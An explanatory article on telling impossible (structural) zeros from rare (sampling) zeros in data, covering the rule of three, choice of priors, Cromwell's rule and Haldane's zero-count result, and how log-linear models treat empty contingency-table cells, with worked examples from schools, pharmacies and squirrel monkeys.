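# Telling impossible situations from rare ones when training data is silent

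## What separates a case that cannot happen from one that has not happened yet?

A combination of characteristics can be absent from a dataset because it is impossible, so no further data would ever contain it, or because it is uncommon and the sample missed it. Statisticians call the first a structural zero and the second a sampling zero. Both appear in the data as a count of 0. The distinction comes from the analysis of tables of counts, but it also matters for machine learning. A program that learns from examples will eventually encounter situations that its examples do not include, and it will either rule them out or allow for them.

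### Two empty cells

A contingency table is a table of counts for every combination of two or more categories, and each combination has its own cell. Suppose a researcher draws 160 pupils from a town whose secondary schools take nobody under eleven, and sorts them by age and school (the numbers are invented):

| Age | Primary school, with nursery class | Secondary school |
|---|---|---|
| 3 | 40 | 0 |
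| 11 | 1 | 59 |
| 14 | 0 | 60 |

Two cells in the town's table hold a zero. One is for three-year-olds at secondary school, which *Using saturated count models for user-friendly synthesis of categorical data* (Jackson, Mitra and colleagues, 2021) gives as an example of a structural zero. The admission rule makes the true probability of that cell exactly zero, so it would stay empty however long a researcher kept counting under the same rule.

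The fourteen-year-old in primary school is another matter. A child might have missed years of schooling through illness, say, and joined a class of much younger pupils. For England as a whole, Explore education statistics' *Pupil characteristics*, a government table, shows 1,829 pupils aged 11 in state-funded primary schools in 2021/22, then 153 aged 12, two aged 13, none aged 14 and one aged 15. It would be odd to conclude that English primary schools can have a pupil of 13 or 15 but not one of 14. (The government counted all pupils and did not sample them, so the word "sampling" fits a little loosely here. Such a pupil could have existed, and that year none did.)

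Junker (2007), in *36-720*, a set of lecture notes from a statistics course at Carnegie Mellon University, explains that a sampling zero has a probability above zero, so its cell will eventually fill if the sample keeps growing. That may take a large sample. Junker's example is a true/false test with ten questions, which has 2<sup>10</sup> = 1,024 possible answer sheets, many of them with a probability of one in a thousand or less. Even if all 1,024 were equally likely, 1,000 students would leave about 385 of them unused, though all of them are possible.

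In other tables nearly every cell is impossible. Structural zeros often make up more than 90–95% of the cells in real datasets, according to *Disclosure risk assessment with Bayesian non-parametric hierarchical modelling* (2024). The empty cells in a table may therefore be almost all impossible or almost all just not yet observed, and the two kinds look alike. In the school example, knowing the admission rule and checking the neighbouring ages separated the two zeros.

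### Support, belief and models of the world

A probability distribution assigns each case a number between 0 and 1, and the numbers add up to 1. Its support is the set of cases with probability above zero. Whether a missing case is impossible or just rare depends on whether it belongs to the support of the true distribution. It is a sampling zero if it does and a structural zero if it doesn't.

Counts alone can leave it unclear whether a case is impossible or just hasn't happened yet. In *Algebraic Bayesian analysis of contingency tables with possibly zero-probability cells*, Consonni and Pistone analyze 292 new cases of five types of cancer in Alaska in 1989. Men with ovarian cancer and women with prostate cancer are structural zeros. The table also has five men and no women with stomach cancer. Two patterns of support fit these counts, one that includes women with stomach cancer and one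 that excludes them. Doctors know from evidence outside the table that women get stomach cancer.

Statisticians describe this sort of outside knowledge as a prior, the degree of belief a person holds before seeing the data. To get the posterior, the degree of belief afterwards, Bayes' rule multiplies the prior for each hypothesis by the probability of the data under that hypothesis, then rescales the results to add up to 1. Someone who began with even odds between the two Alaskan patterns should lean towards the one without women after seeing the zero, because a zero was certain under that pattern. How far to lean depends on the size of the sample and on how rare the cancer would be in women if they could have it. A doctor starts out almost certain that they can, and the 71 women in the table, none with stomach cancer, hardly change that.

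A prior of exactly zero is dangerous because a person or program that rules a case out completely can never learn that it was possible. Bayes' rule updates a prior by multiplying it, and zero times anything is zero. Even observing the case would not help, since the calculation would then be 0 divided by 0, which is undefined.

Language models, the programs behind chatbots, also produce probability distributions, but over text. At each point in a sentence, the model gives every word in its vocabulary a probability of coming next. (Strictly, these are tokens, which can be pieces of words.) The probability of a sentence is the product of its words' probabilities. Suppose a model gives "Snow" a probability of 0.001 as the first word, "fell" 0.05 after "Snow", and "upward" 0.0001 after "Snow fell". "Snow fell upward" then has a probability of five in a billion. If "overnight" has a probability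 of 0.02 after "Snow fell", then "Snow fell overnight" has a probability of one in a million.

The probability a model assigns to a sentence cannot by itself show that the event described is impossible, for two reasons. The standard calculation gives every word a probability above zero, so no sentence gets exactly zero, and descriptions of impossible events get small positive probabilities, as descriptions of rare events do. The probability is also that of the wording, and the event itself may be far more or less likely. Children's stories are full of talking animals, so a sentence about one can be fairly probable, while each extra word in an accurate report of an ordinary event makes the report as a whole less probable.

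A world model is a system's internal representation of how the world works, which it can use to judge cases it has never seen. Someone who understands what secondary schools are for can rule out a three-year-old pupil without checking the town's school registers. The same person would hesitate to rule out a fourteen-year-old in primary school, and could explain how that might happen. A world model can be wrong or out of date, in which case the system's judgements of what is possible will be too.

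### Where impossibility comes from

Some cases are impossible by definition or logic. Klimova and Rudas (2016), in *Testing the fit of relational models*, describe a study in which researchers exposed calves to pneumonia twice to see whether a first infection gave immunity. No calf can have a second infection without a first. Consonni and Pistone point out that a person whose highest qualification is a college degree cannot have a lower highest qualification five years later. No later discovery will fill these cells of a table, though a change in the wording might. Junker lists drivers who have a licence and have had a licence suspended as a clear structural zero. That works if the suspension is still running, but if the column means "ever suspended", everyone who got their licence back belongs in the cell.

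Other cases are impossible by physical law. The air at a weather station cannot be at −300 °C, because nothing can be colder than −273.15 °C. A broken sensor can still report −300 °C, so an impossible value in the data is usually a sign of a fault. Physical laws do not change, but people can be wrong about what they rule out. *Bounding interventional queries from generalized incomplete contingency tables* (2025) gives a three-legged man as an example of a structural zero, but Frank Lentini, a Sicilian-born showman who performed in American circuses in the twentieth century, had three legs.

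Other cases are impossible only because of a rule or the way somebody designed a study. One is the three-year-old in secondary school, which Jackson and colleagues offer as an example of the impossible. The example fails outside the invented town. Explore education statistics' *Funded early education and childcare* records 2,153 three-year-olds in England's state-funded secondary schools in January 2020. Most of these schools are all-through schools, which teach young children and teenagers in one institution. Explore education statistics' *Schools, pupils and their characteristics* includes all-through schools in its totals for secondary schools and notes that their number is growing.

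This sort of impossibility can end after a system has finished training. A model trained on the invented town's records would correctly learn that the town's secondary schools have no three-year-olds. It would become wrong when the first all-through school opened there, even though its training data had been accurate. Similarly, no country's national law allowed two women to marry each other until 1 April 2001, when the Netherlands opened marriage to same-sex couples. A program trained on the world's marriage registers in 2000 would have found no exception to this rule, and the rule would have become false within months.

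Study design can leave a cell empty even when many such cases exist. To estimate the size of an animal population, ecologists catch and mark some animals, release them, and later catch a second batch. Animals that escape both times are never recorded, so their cell is empty. In Junker's worked example, 11 animals turn up in both catches, 34 only in the first, and 43 only in the second. If the two catches are independent, about 133 animals escaped both times, more than the 88 that were caught. The study has zero chance of recording these animals, even though they are the majority of the population. Training data can have the same kind of gap. Hospital records, for example, don't include people who stayed at home.

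Sometimes it is unclear whether an unobserved case is possible at all. Klimova and Rudas discuss a study of bait for swimming crabs, in which traps with fish caught 11 crabs, traps with sugarcane caught 2, and traps with both caught 36. Nobody set a trap without bait. The fourth case, a crab caught in a trap without bait, exists only if some crabs would enter one, and the researchers cannot tell whether any would from the 49 crabs they caught.

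A list of impossible cases deserves more suspicion when it was drawn from the data. Hu, Akande and Wang (2020), in *Multiple Imputation and Synthetic Data Generation with the R Package NPBayesImputeCat*, give some sound examples of impossible cases, such as a dead patient with a pulse. But the structural zeros (combinations treated as impossible) in their own demonstration are eight pairings of age and education, including a 17-year-old with a bachelor's degree. They derived these from one year of the American Community Survey, a large household survey in the United States. The survey shows that such graduates are very rare, but a few prodigies have earned a degree by that age. The list does no harm in a software demonstration, but a system that used it to check real applicants would reject a few of them as errors.

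### Two ways to be wrong

Turning away the 17-year-old graduate treats a rare case as impossible. When a system rules out a case, nobody plans for it. The Independent's *American Airlines repeatedly mistakes 101-year-old woman for a baby* describes an example. Patricia, a former nurse, was 101, and the airline's booking system treated her year of birth as 2022 instead of 1922. In effect, it could not handle a passenger over a hundred. Staff expected a small child, so on one occasion nobody had arranged a wheelchair and she had to wait for one before she could leave the plane. The same mistake had happened the year before. The airline could have allowed for centenarians with very little effort, perhaps by adding one question at booking.

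The opposite error is to treat the impossible as possible. Often this only wastes effort, as when a town equips its secondary schools for three-year-olds, whom they will never admit. It can do more damage in statistical work. Because probabilities add up to 1, a model that assigns some probability to impossible cells has less left for the possible ones, and the loss can be large when more than nine in ten cells are impossible. *Disclosure risk assessment with Bayesian non-parametric hierarchical modelling* warns that a model's estimates can "deteriorate dramatically" if it ignores impossible cells.

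Treating an impossible case as merely rare can also do much more harm than the reverse. For example, suppose a pharmacy program calculates a baby's paracetamol dose at 15 milligrams per kilogram of body weight. A baby who weighs 7.0 kilograms should get 105 milligrams, but someone leaves out the decimal point and types 70. No baby weighs 70 kilograms, but a program that accepts the figure as unusual will recommend 1,050 milligrams, ten times the right dose. If the program rejected the entry, the pharmacist would only have to spend a few seconds retyping it.

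So at the airline desk, excluding the strange case did more harm than allowing for it, and at the pharmacy the opposite was true. But a designer can't make this choice once for a whole program. If the same pharmacy software refused every weight above 200 kilograms, it would catch some typing errors but also reject the correct weight of the occasional adult who weighs 210.

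## How much does it prove that something has never been observed?

Suppose the pharmacy has 3,000 past prescriptions on file, and none is for an adult over 200 kilograms or a baby of 70 kilograms. The count is 0 for both, although such adults exist and such babies don't. How much we can learn from the file about either case depends on the file's size and on how rare a possible case might be.

### The chance of missing a possible case

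Let θ (theta), the occurrence rate, be the chance that a case appears in one observation if it is possible. The chance that it is absent is then 1 − θ for one observation and (1 − θ)<sup>n</sup> for all of n independent observations. If the case is impossible, the chance that it is absent from all of them is 1, however large n is. Never having observed a case is therefore evidence that it is impossible only to the extent that (1 − θ)<sup>n</sup> is below 1.

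For a file of 3,000 prescriptions, the figures are:

| Occurrence rate (θ) | Expected number in the file | Chance that the file has none |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 300 | 10 | 0.004% |
| 1 in 1,000 | 3 | 5% |
| 1 in 3,000 | 1 | 37% |
| 1 in 30,000 | 0.1 | 90% |
| 1 in 300,000 | 0.01 | 99% |

If one prescription in 30,000 is for an adult over 200 kilograms, nine files in ten will contain no such patient. A pharmacist who calls a case impossible whenever the file has none will be right about the babies and wrong about the adults nine times in ten. No cleverer analysis of the count would help, because those nine files show the same zero that an impossible case would produce. The dividing line lies around 1/n. A zero is strong evidence against rates well above 1/n and almost no evidence against rates well below it. To have a 95% chance of finding even one of these adults, the pharmacy would need about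 90,000 prescriptions. (The total probability of everything absent from the file, its missing mass, is often easier to estimate than the probability of any one absent case.)

The philosopher C. D. Broad used two bags of counters to describe the same difficulty in *Hr. von Wright on the Logic of Induction (III.)* (1944). One bag holds only white counters, while the other holds an enormous number of counters, a very few of which are not white. Suppose the second bag holds a million counters, three of them black. Someone who draws from it 100,000 times, putting the counter back each time, has a 74% chance of seeing only white counters.

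The formula also assumes the observations are independent. If the 3,000 prescriptions are repeats for 100 regular patients, they are closer to 100 observations than 3,000.

### The rule of three

Observing no cases of something doesn't prove that its rate is zero, but it does limit how high the rate is likely to be. The usual 95% upper limit is the rate θ at which the chance of seeing no cases in n observations is 5%, so (1 − θ)<sup>n</sup> = 0.05. Taking natural logarithms gives n × ln(1 − θ) = −2.996. For small rates, ln(1 − θ) is almost exactly −θ, so θ is about 3/n, which statisticians call the rule of three. For 3,000 prescriptions with no cases, the limit is 0.1%. For 99% confidence, the limit is about 4.6/n.

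*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting series of keyhole operations with no deaths or even no complications. A surgeon who has done 60 operations without a death can claim only that the death rate is probably below 5%. The same arithmetic limits what a series of tests without a failure can show about an AI model.

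The 95% means that if the true rate were above the ceiling of 3/n, there would have been less than a 5% chance of seeing no cases in n observations. The probability that the rate is below the ceiling also depends on what was plausible beforehand, so it need not be 95%. More data lower the ceiling, but the interval always starts at zero, so it always contains both zero and some small positive rates.

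*The Role of Informative Priors in Zero-Numerator Problems* (Winkler, Smith and Fryback, 2002) discusses a new contrast agent, a substance given to patients to make scans clearer. The old agent causes a serious reaction in 15 out of 10,000 patients. None of the first 167 patients given the new agent has such a reaction, so the rule of three puts its risk below 1.8%, a ceiling twelve times the old agent's risk. If the two agents were equally dangerous, there would still be a 78% chance of seeing no reactions in 167 patients, so this result is very weak evidence that the new agent is safer.

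The ceiling is also a poor estimate of the actual rate. According to *Exploring the scientific underpinnings of investigating safety signals*, an article on drug safety, regulatory guidance applies the rule of three to side effects that never appeared in trials and were found only after the drug went on sale. This can make a side effect look more common than it is. If nobody in a trial of 300 people had a particular side effect, the rule gives 1%, even if the true rate is one in a million.

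Winkler and colleagues came to the subject through a similar problem. Smith's newborn daughter, Casey, was the first baby to test positive in an experimental screening programme, after about 13,000 correct negatives. The disorder affects about one baby in 250,000. The probability that Casey had it depended on the test's false-positive rate, and the test had given no false positives so far. A rate of zero would have made it certain that she was ill. The rule-of-three ceiling, 3 in 13,000, made the probability a little under 2%. After talking to medical experts, Winkler and colleagues thought the most reasonable rate was 1 in 14,000, which made the probability about 5%. Choosing a high false-positive rate to be cautious would have meant underestimating the chance that a baby was ill.

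### The same zero under two priors

A person needs a prior to get from a ceiling to the probability that a case is possible. Suppose the pharmacist starts with even odds that a case is possible, then finds none in 3,000 prescriptions. If the case is impossible, the probability of finding none is 1. If it is possible, the probability is (1 − θ)<sup>3,000</sup>, where θ is the case's rate. The pharmacist doesn't know θ, so they have to average this probability over the values θ might have, weighting each value by how plausible it is. If that average is L, Bayes' rule gives a probability of L/(1 + L) that the case is possible.

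One option is a uniform prior, which treats every rate between 0 and 1 as equally plausible. We can compute the average one prescription at a time. The first prescription lacks the case with probability 1/2. Its absence makes low rates more plausible, so the second prescription lacks it with probability 2/3, the third with probability 3/4, and so on up to 3,000/3,001. When we multiply these fractions, nearly everything cancels, leaving L = 1/3,001. The probability that the case is possible is then 1/3,002, or 0.03%.

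Another option is a prior that puts more weight on low rates, such as Beta(0.1, 1), one of the beta distributions statisticians often use to describe beliefs about an unknown rate. You can draw a rate from it by picking a number uniformly between 0 and 1 and raising it to the tenth power. Half of the rates drawn this way are below one in a thousand, and 13% are below one in a billion. The chances of each successive miss are now 1/1.1, 2/2.1, 3/3.1 and so on up to 3,000/3,000.1. Their product is about 0.43, so the probability that the case is possible is 0.43/1.43, or about 30%.

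| | Uniform prior | Beta(0.1, 1) prior |
|---|---|---|
| Prior belief that the rate is below 1 in 3,000, if the case is possible | 0.03% | 45% |
| Chance of finding none in 3,000, if the case is possible (L) | 0.03% | 43% |
| Probability that the case is possible, after finding none | 0.03% | 30% |

The top row explains the other two. After 3,000 cases without the event, the rates that remain plausible are mostly those below 1 in 3,000, and the two priors assign vastly different probabilities to such rates.

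The choice of prior has to rest on knowledge other than the zero itself, such as how rare similar cases have turned out to be. If the case is possible, the zero is about 1,300 times more probable under Beta(0.1, 1) than under the uniform prior, but a prior with more weight on low rates fits even better. With Beta(0.01, 1), L is 92% and the probability that the case is possible is 48%. The best possible fit is a prior with all its weight at a rate of zero, which means the case is impossible. A pharmacist who chooses the prior that best fits the zero will therefore end up back at even odds.

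Winkler and colleagues show that statisticians' standard priors for expressing ignorance give very different results when the count is zero. For the contrast agent, the 95% ceiling on the risk ranges from 1.8% to arbitrarily close to zero, depending on the prior. They recommend using real knowledge instead. Their own prior for the new agent has the old agent's risk, 0.15%, as its average, with a 95% chance that the risk is below 0.75%. After the 167 patients, the estimated risk falls to 0.022%, even though those patients would probably have had no reactions at the old rate either. The estimate falls this far because the prior carries only as much weight as 28 patients. A prior with the same average and the weight of 5,000 patients would leave the estimate at 0.145%. The pharmacist or radiologist therefore has to judge how much weight to give the average, as well as what the average is.

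### When an absence counts for more

Language learning is a good place to study this problem. English speakers say "She told him the story" but hardly ever "She explained him the story". Children learn to avoid the second sentence even though few adults tell them it is wrong, so they have to work it out from never hearing it.

Zhao (2026), in *From Novel Combinations to Informative Absence*, splits a form's occurrence rate into two parts, θ = q × r. Here q is the chance that an occasion calls for the form's meaning, and r is the chance that a speaker who wants to express that meaning chooses this form, if the grammar permits it. A form might turn up on 21% of occasions because its meaning comes up 35% of the time and speakers then choose the form 60% of the time, or because those figures are 70% and 30%. An observer can separate these explanations by also recording when the meaning comes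 up, but not by counting the form alone, however long the count goes on.

Failing to observe something is no evidence against its existence if there was no opportunity to observe it. A pharmacy in a children's hospital could file a million prescriptions without one for an adult over 200 kilograms, and its staff would have learned nothing about whether such adults exist.

Zhao measures the evidence in a run of absences as −ln L, which grows as L shrinks. If θ is known, the evidence grows in proportion to n. At a known rate of 1 in 1,000, another 2,300 absences always make L ten times smaller. If θ is uncertain, each absence makes a low rate more believable, so the next absence adds less evidence. Under a Beta(0.1, 1) prior, the tenth absence multiplies L by 0.99 and the thousandth by 0.9999. The evidence then grows only with the logarithm of n. Making L ten times smaller takes ten billion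 times as much data, so the pharmacy would have to go from 3,000 prescriptions to 30 trillion.

Collecting absences in different contexts can help much more than collecting extra ones in the same context. Zhao compares sixteen absences in one context, such as a single speaker, with sixteen spread over several. Each context has its own unknown rate, with an average of 20%. If all sixteen absences come from one context, L is 0.234, because a single low rate would explain them all. L falls to 0.071 if they are spread over four contexts and to 0.028 if they are spread over sixteen. For a listener who started with even odds, the probability that the form is permitted would be 19% after sixteen absences from one speaker and 3% after one absence from each of sixteen speakers.

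Zhao proves that observing the absences across more contexts never weakens the evidence, whatever the spread of rates, as long as each new context has an independently drawn rate. The gain is smaller when the overall average is also uncertain, since the form might be rare everywhere. In Zhao's example, L then falls only from 0.379 in one context to 0.200 in sixteen. If the listener stays in one context and is unsure of both the local rate and the average, the evidence grows even more slowly, as the logarithm of the logarithm of n.

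Experience with related cases can supply the missing knowledge about θ. Zhao considers a learner who is 80% sure that a form is permitted and then fails to hear it sixteen times, four times in each of four contexts. The learner has already checked twelve times whether comparable forms, known to be permitted, were in use. If none of those checks found one, the sixteen absences lower the learner's confidence only to 70%. If three did, it falls to 27%, and if six did, to 4%. A learner who has found comparable forms to be common has more reason to expect to hear this one if it is permitted, so the same absences are stronger evidence that it isn't.

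Learners seem to consider whether a missing form had a chance to occur. Zhao reanalysed five experiments in which Samara and colleagues (2025) taught small artificial languages to adults and children. Some words appeared in only one of two constructions. Two groups heard the same sentences equally often, but the constructions had different meanings for one group and the same meaning for the other, so in the second case a speaker who used one construction could have used the other. Everyone then rated unfamiliar combinations on a five-point scale. Learners rated a familiar word in the construction where they had never heard it lower than a new word, and this gap was 0.85 points larger when the constructions shared a meaning. The difference appeared in all five experiments. Zhao also found that these ratings slightly improved predictions of what the same people would say, raising the probability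 assigned to their actual choices by about 4%.

That prediction rests on mathematics for now, because none of these experiments spread a fixed number of absences over more or fewer contexts. Zhao's analysis of recorded family conversations does show that rates vary between sources, since families differ in how often they use "a" or "the" with the same noun in the same grammatical role. But the beta distributions fitted these data poorly at low rates. In children's speech, the chance that sixteen randomly chosen nouns would all lack an article was 14% under the model, while the true figure was 5%. This is a serious weakness because the argument from absence depends on low rates. A learner who relied on the model would treat a run of sixteen absences as weaker evidence than it was.

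### Can a probability be exactly zero?

No evidence can revise a prior of exactly zero, so some writers think nobody should use one. The statistician Dennis Lindley advised against priors of 0 and 1 for anything except statements of logic or arithmetic. He called this Cromwell's rule, after a 1650 letter in which Oliver Cromwell begged the Church of Scotland to consider that it might be mistaken. Lindley thought people should give even the claim that the moon is made of green cheese a small probability, perhaps one in a million, so that samples brought back by astronauts could change their minds.

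The AI safety writer Eliezer Yudkowsky goes further in *0 And 1 Are Not Probabilities* and proposes removing 0 and 1 from probability theory. His argument uses log odds, which turn the multiplication in Bayes' rule into addition. Even odds are 0 decibels, and a probability of 0.0001 is about −40. Evidence that is 100 times more likely if a claim is true than if it is false adds 20 decibels, which would raise a claim from −40 to −20, or a probability of about 1%. A probability of 0 is minus infinity decibels, which no finite amount of evidence can reach. The pharmacy's 3,000 absences lower the odds that a case is possible by 35 decibels under the uniform prior and by less than 4 under Beta(0.1, 1). Yudkowsky admits that under his proposal mathematicians would have to rederive theorems that rely on probabilities adding up to 1.

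An argument older than Lindley's rule points the other way. Etz and Wagenmakers (2015), in *J. B. S. Haldane's Contribution to the Bayes Factor Hypothesis Test*, trace it to a puzzle that Broad published in 1918. Someone examines 3,000 objects from a class of a million and finds that none has a certain property. Suppose, following the eighteenth-century mathematician Laplace, that every possible total of objects with the property, from zero to a million, was equally probable beforehand. The chance that the next object lacks the property is then 3,001/3,002, but the chance that all million lack it is only 3,001/1,000,001, or 0.3%. A general law would stay improbable until someone had examined almost the whole class. Harold Jeffreys, a geophysicist and a founder of modern Bayesian statistics, called this preposterous because it would mean nobody could ever be reasonably sure that apple trees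 would always bear apples.

The problem is the prior, which gives the law "none of them has it" a probability of one in 1,000,001 before any observations. In an infinite class, or with a smooth curve over all rates such as the uniform prior, the law's probability starts at exactly zero and stays there. In *A Free Course Book on Bayesian Inference*, Wagenmakers and Matzke describe this as denying, without evidence, that any general law is ever true. It also breaks Cromwell's rule, because a statistician who spreads belief smoothly over all rates to avoid ruling anything out still rules out the hypothesis that the rate is zero.

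In papers published between 1919 and 1923, Jeffreys and the mathematician Dorothy Wrinch remedied this by giving the law its own prior probability, however large the class. The even odds in the pharmacy example did the same. *Harold Jeffreys's Theory of Probability Revisited* (2008) counts the idea, in the form Jeffreys later gave it, among the major advances of his best-known book. As Etz and Wagenmakers show, the biologist J. B. S. Haldane worked out the case of a zero count in a 1932 paper. If k is the prior probability that the rate is zero, and a uniform prior covers the other rates, then after n absences the probability that the rate is zero is (n + 1)k/(nk + 1). For someone who initially gave the law one chance in a thousand, its probability would rise to 75% after 3,000 absences. With Beta(0.1, 1) in place of the uniform prior, it would rise from 0.1% to only 0.2%.

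One of Haldane's examples of a probable law was that no hydrogen atom has an atomic weight between 1.9 and 2.1. He called the reasons for it good but inconclusive, and pointed to very large samples in which no exception had been found. The journal received his paper in November 1931. Within weeks, the chemist Harold Urey and his colleagues announced the discovery of deuterium, a form of hydrogen with an atomic weight of 2.014. About one hydrogen atom in 6,400 in seawater is deuterium, so those samples had contained many exceptions. Chemists had missed them because their measurements could not detect them, which in Zhao's terms means that the observations had offered no opportunity.

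### Believing in a zero without being certain

The two camps disagree less than they seem to, because a person can give the hypothesis "the rate is zero" a probability below 1. The pharmacist with the uniform prior ends up 99.97% sure that the case is impossible and leaves 0.03% for the alternative. To predict the next prescription, the pharmacist multiplies that 0.03% by the expected rate if the case is possible, now 1 in 3,002, and gets about one in nine million. With a Beta(0.1, 1) prior, the prediction is about one in 100,000. Neither prediction is zero, which should satisfy Lindley, and the law still has the separate probability that Wrinch and Jeffreys wanted.

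MacTutor's *Harold Jeffreys on Probability* reproduces a passage in which Jeffreys says that the laws of science are only probable, and that one contrary fact can turn a practically certain law into an impossible one. His example was Newton's law of gravitation, which fitted the planets, moons and comets remarkably well but failed as a universal law because of Mercury's orbit.

Yudkowsky could still object that the hypothesis itself contains an exact zero. He could replace it with a rate of one in a trillion and the result would barely change, because no pharmacy's file would ever show the difference. Lindley, Jeffreys and Yudkowsky leave open how much weight to give the zero and which rates to expect if the rate isn't zero. These choices can matter more than whether the hypothesis uses an exact zero.

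Suppose that after 3,000 prescriptions, none of them for an adult over 200 kilograms, one arrives for a patient of 210 kilograms. The weight could be a typing error, and suppose such errors produce a weight over 200 once in 100,000 prescriptions. Both pharmacists began with even odds that such patients exist. The one who used the Beta(0.1, 1) prior now thinks it 65% likely that they do. The one who used the uniform prior thinks it only 1% likely, and will almost certainly dismiss a real patient's weight as a typing error.

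## How do statisticians handle the empty cells of a table?

Statisticians use the other counts in the row and column of an empty cell in a contingency table to estimate how many observations the cell should have held. The pharmacist had no such counts to compare with, only a single zero.

### The log-linear model

The simplest estimate assumes that rows and columns are independent, meaning that an observation's row gives no information about its column. The expected count in a cell is its row total times its column total, divided by the grand total. If 40 of 200 patients smoke and 10 of the 200 have a rare blood type, the expected number of smokers with that blood type is 40 × 10 / 200 = 2.

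Taking logarithms turns this multiplication into addition. The logarithm of the expected count is then the sum of a constant, a term for the row and a term for the column, so statisticians call this a log-linear model. They can add further terms for categories that tend to occur together. They usually fit the model by maximum likelihood, choosing the term values that make the observed table most probable.

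An observed count of zero is not a problem in itself, because a cell with an expected count of 2 will sometimes be empty. But the model cannot represent an impossible cell, whose expected count is zero, because the logarithm of zero is minus infinity and no finite terms add up to that. Junker advises leaving such cells out of both the table and the model, and printing a dash instead of a 0.

Leaving cells out changes how statisticians test the model. They often measure its misfit with G², which is twice the sum of observed × ln(observed/expected) over the cells. If the model is right and the counts are large enough, G² should be near the degrees of freedom, which is the number of cells minus the number of estimated terms in the model. Removing a cell usually takes away one degree of freedom.

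### Six squirrel monkeys

The manual for the statistics package SAS works through a table from a textbook by the statistician Stephen Fienberg. The table records 220 genital displays among six squirrel monkeys, known as r to w. Its rows give the active monkey in each display and its columns the passive one.

| Active | r | s | t | u | v | w |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| r | – | 1 | 5 | 8 | 9 | 0 |
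| s | 29 | – | 14 | 46 | 4 | 0 |
| t | 0 | 0 | – | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| u | 2 | 3 | 1 | – | 38 | 2 |
| v | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | – | 1 |
| w | 9 | 25 | 4 | 6 | 13 | – |

No monkey can be both active and passive in the same display, so the diagonal cells are structural zeros. The SAS analysis removes them and tests whether the two roles are independent in the remaining cells, a model called quasi-independence. (Ordinary independence could never hold here, since knowing that s is active already rules out s as the passive monkey.)

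The other empty cells are sampling zeros, and most of them stay in the analysis. The model gives them small positive expected counts, such as 0.12 for v displaying to t and 0.39 for v displaying to u. Those two are low because v was active only once in the study. The highest expected count among these cells is 1.65, for s displaying to w.

Monkey t was never active, so its row total is zero and the model would have to predict zero for every cell in the row. SAS deletes the row for this reason, although nothing in the table shows that t was incapable of displaying.

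Without that row, the table has 30 cells, five of them on the diagonal. The model estimates ten terms: a constant, four for the rows and five for the columns. The analyst's choice of which zeros to remove then has a large effect on the test:

| Treatment of the zeros | Cells | Degrees of freedom | G² |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remove the diagonal, keep the other zeros | 25 | 15 | 135 |
| Keep every zero | 30 | 20 | 209 |
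| Remove every empty cell | 19 | 9 | 122 |

All three tests strongly reject the model, which does fit the data poorly. For example, monkey u displayed to v 38 times, while quasi-independence predicts about 16. But keeping the diagonal adds 74 to G² only because no monkey displayed to itself.

In other tables, this choice can reverse the result. Junker gives an example in which people compare three colas two at a time. Five prefer A to B and eight prefer B to A; six prefer A to C and twelve prefer C to A; twelve prefer B to C and fifteen prefer C to B. The diagonal of the table is empty because nobody can prefer a cola to itself. With the diagonal removed, quasi-independence fits perfectly, so G² is 0. An analyst who kept the diagonal as ordinary zeros would get a G² of 48 on four degrees of freedom and firmly reject independence.

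### Zeros that leave no estimate

Sampling zeros can also force an expected count to zero, sometimes for a reason less obvious than monkey t's empty row. Suppose a survey asks three yes/no questions, which gives eight cells, and the model allows each pair of questions to be related. Maximum likelihood then requires the fitted table to match the observed totals for every pair of questions. The only way to change the eight counts without changing those totals is to add some amount to four particular cells and subtract it from the other four.

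In one of Junker's tables, the two empty cells are at opposite corners, such as the cells for answering "yes" to everything and "no" to everything. These cells belong to opposite groups of four, so raising one above zero would make the other negative. No table with eight positive counts has the right totals, so the model has no maximum-likelihood estimate. A computer searching for one will keep moving some of the terms towards infinity.

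Fienberg and Rinaldo (2006), in *Three Centuries of Categorical Data Analysis*, count 28 ways to place two zeros in a table with three questions and two answers to each. Of these, 16 leave no estimate. In 12 of the 16, one of the totals is zero, which an analyst can easily spot. In the other four, every total is positive, so checking the totals doesn't reveal the problem. Such a check misses even more in larger tables. Fienberg and Rinaldo (2012), in *Maximum likelihood estimation in log-linear models*, report that a table with three questions and four answers to each has 113,740 basic patterns of zeros that rule out an estimate, and only 48 of them involve a zero total.

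The number of zeros is a poor guide to whether an estimate exists. In the 2006 paper, a table with 18 of its 27 cells empty has an estimate, while another with only nine empty cells doesn't. Standard software often doesn't detect when an estimate doesn't exist. When Junker fitted the table with the two opposite zeros, the program took 21 rounds of calculation, compared with five for a simpler model, and then reported a result without any warning.

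Large tables almost always contain sampling zeros. *Loglinear modelling of huge contingency tables* (2026) analyses 69 questions from an American social survey, each with three to five possible answers. The full table has more than 10<sup>32</sup> cells, so no survey could fill more than a tiny fraction of them. The paper proposes a method that uses a random sample of the empty cells instead of going through every cell.

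### Adding a little, or leaving cells out

A traditional remedy is to add a small constant to every cell. Junker mentions 0.01 for tables with small counts and 0.5 or 1 for tables with large ones, and notes that this has much the same effect as a Bayesian prior. The size of the constant can greatly change the estimate. Suppose 10 of 50 untreated patients have a complication and none of 50 treated patients do. After adding 0.5 to every cell, the estimated odds of a complication are 26 times lower with treatment. After adding 0.01, they are about 1,250 times lower.

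Replacing zeros with a very small constant can also hide the fact that no estimate exists. Fienberg and Rinaldo replaced each zero in their table with nine empty cells with 0.00000001, in line with advice in the SAS manual at the time. The test gave a p-value of nearly 1, which normally means that the data agree very well with the model. (A p-value is the chance of a misfit at least this large if the model is true.) But with zeros in those nine cells, the model fits the other 18 almost perfectly whatever their counts are, so the test could never have rejected it.

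Their solution, in the 2012 paper, is to find the cells whose expected counts would have to be zero, treat them as structural zeros for that analysis, and recalculate the degrees of freedom. The table with nine zeros has no degrees of freedom left, so the analyst learns that no test is possible. Junker finds a similar procedure "practical but somewhat unappealing", because the cells aren't really impossible. The complaint is fair if anyone later reads the removed cells as a list of things that cannot happen. But the procedure seems better than adding a constant as a way to acknowledge that the data can't support certain estimates. Fienberg and Rinaldo make a similar point about Bayesian methods, which always produce an answer, even though the answer for some terms of the model comes entirely from the prior.

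Exact tests do not rely on large counts. The best known, Fisher's exact test, starts from every table with the same row and column totals as the observed table and adds up the probabilities of those no more likely than the observed one. West and Hankin (2008) extend the test to incomplete tables in *Exact Tests for Two-Way Contingency Tables with Structural Zeros* by including only tables with zeros in the same forbidden cells.

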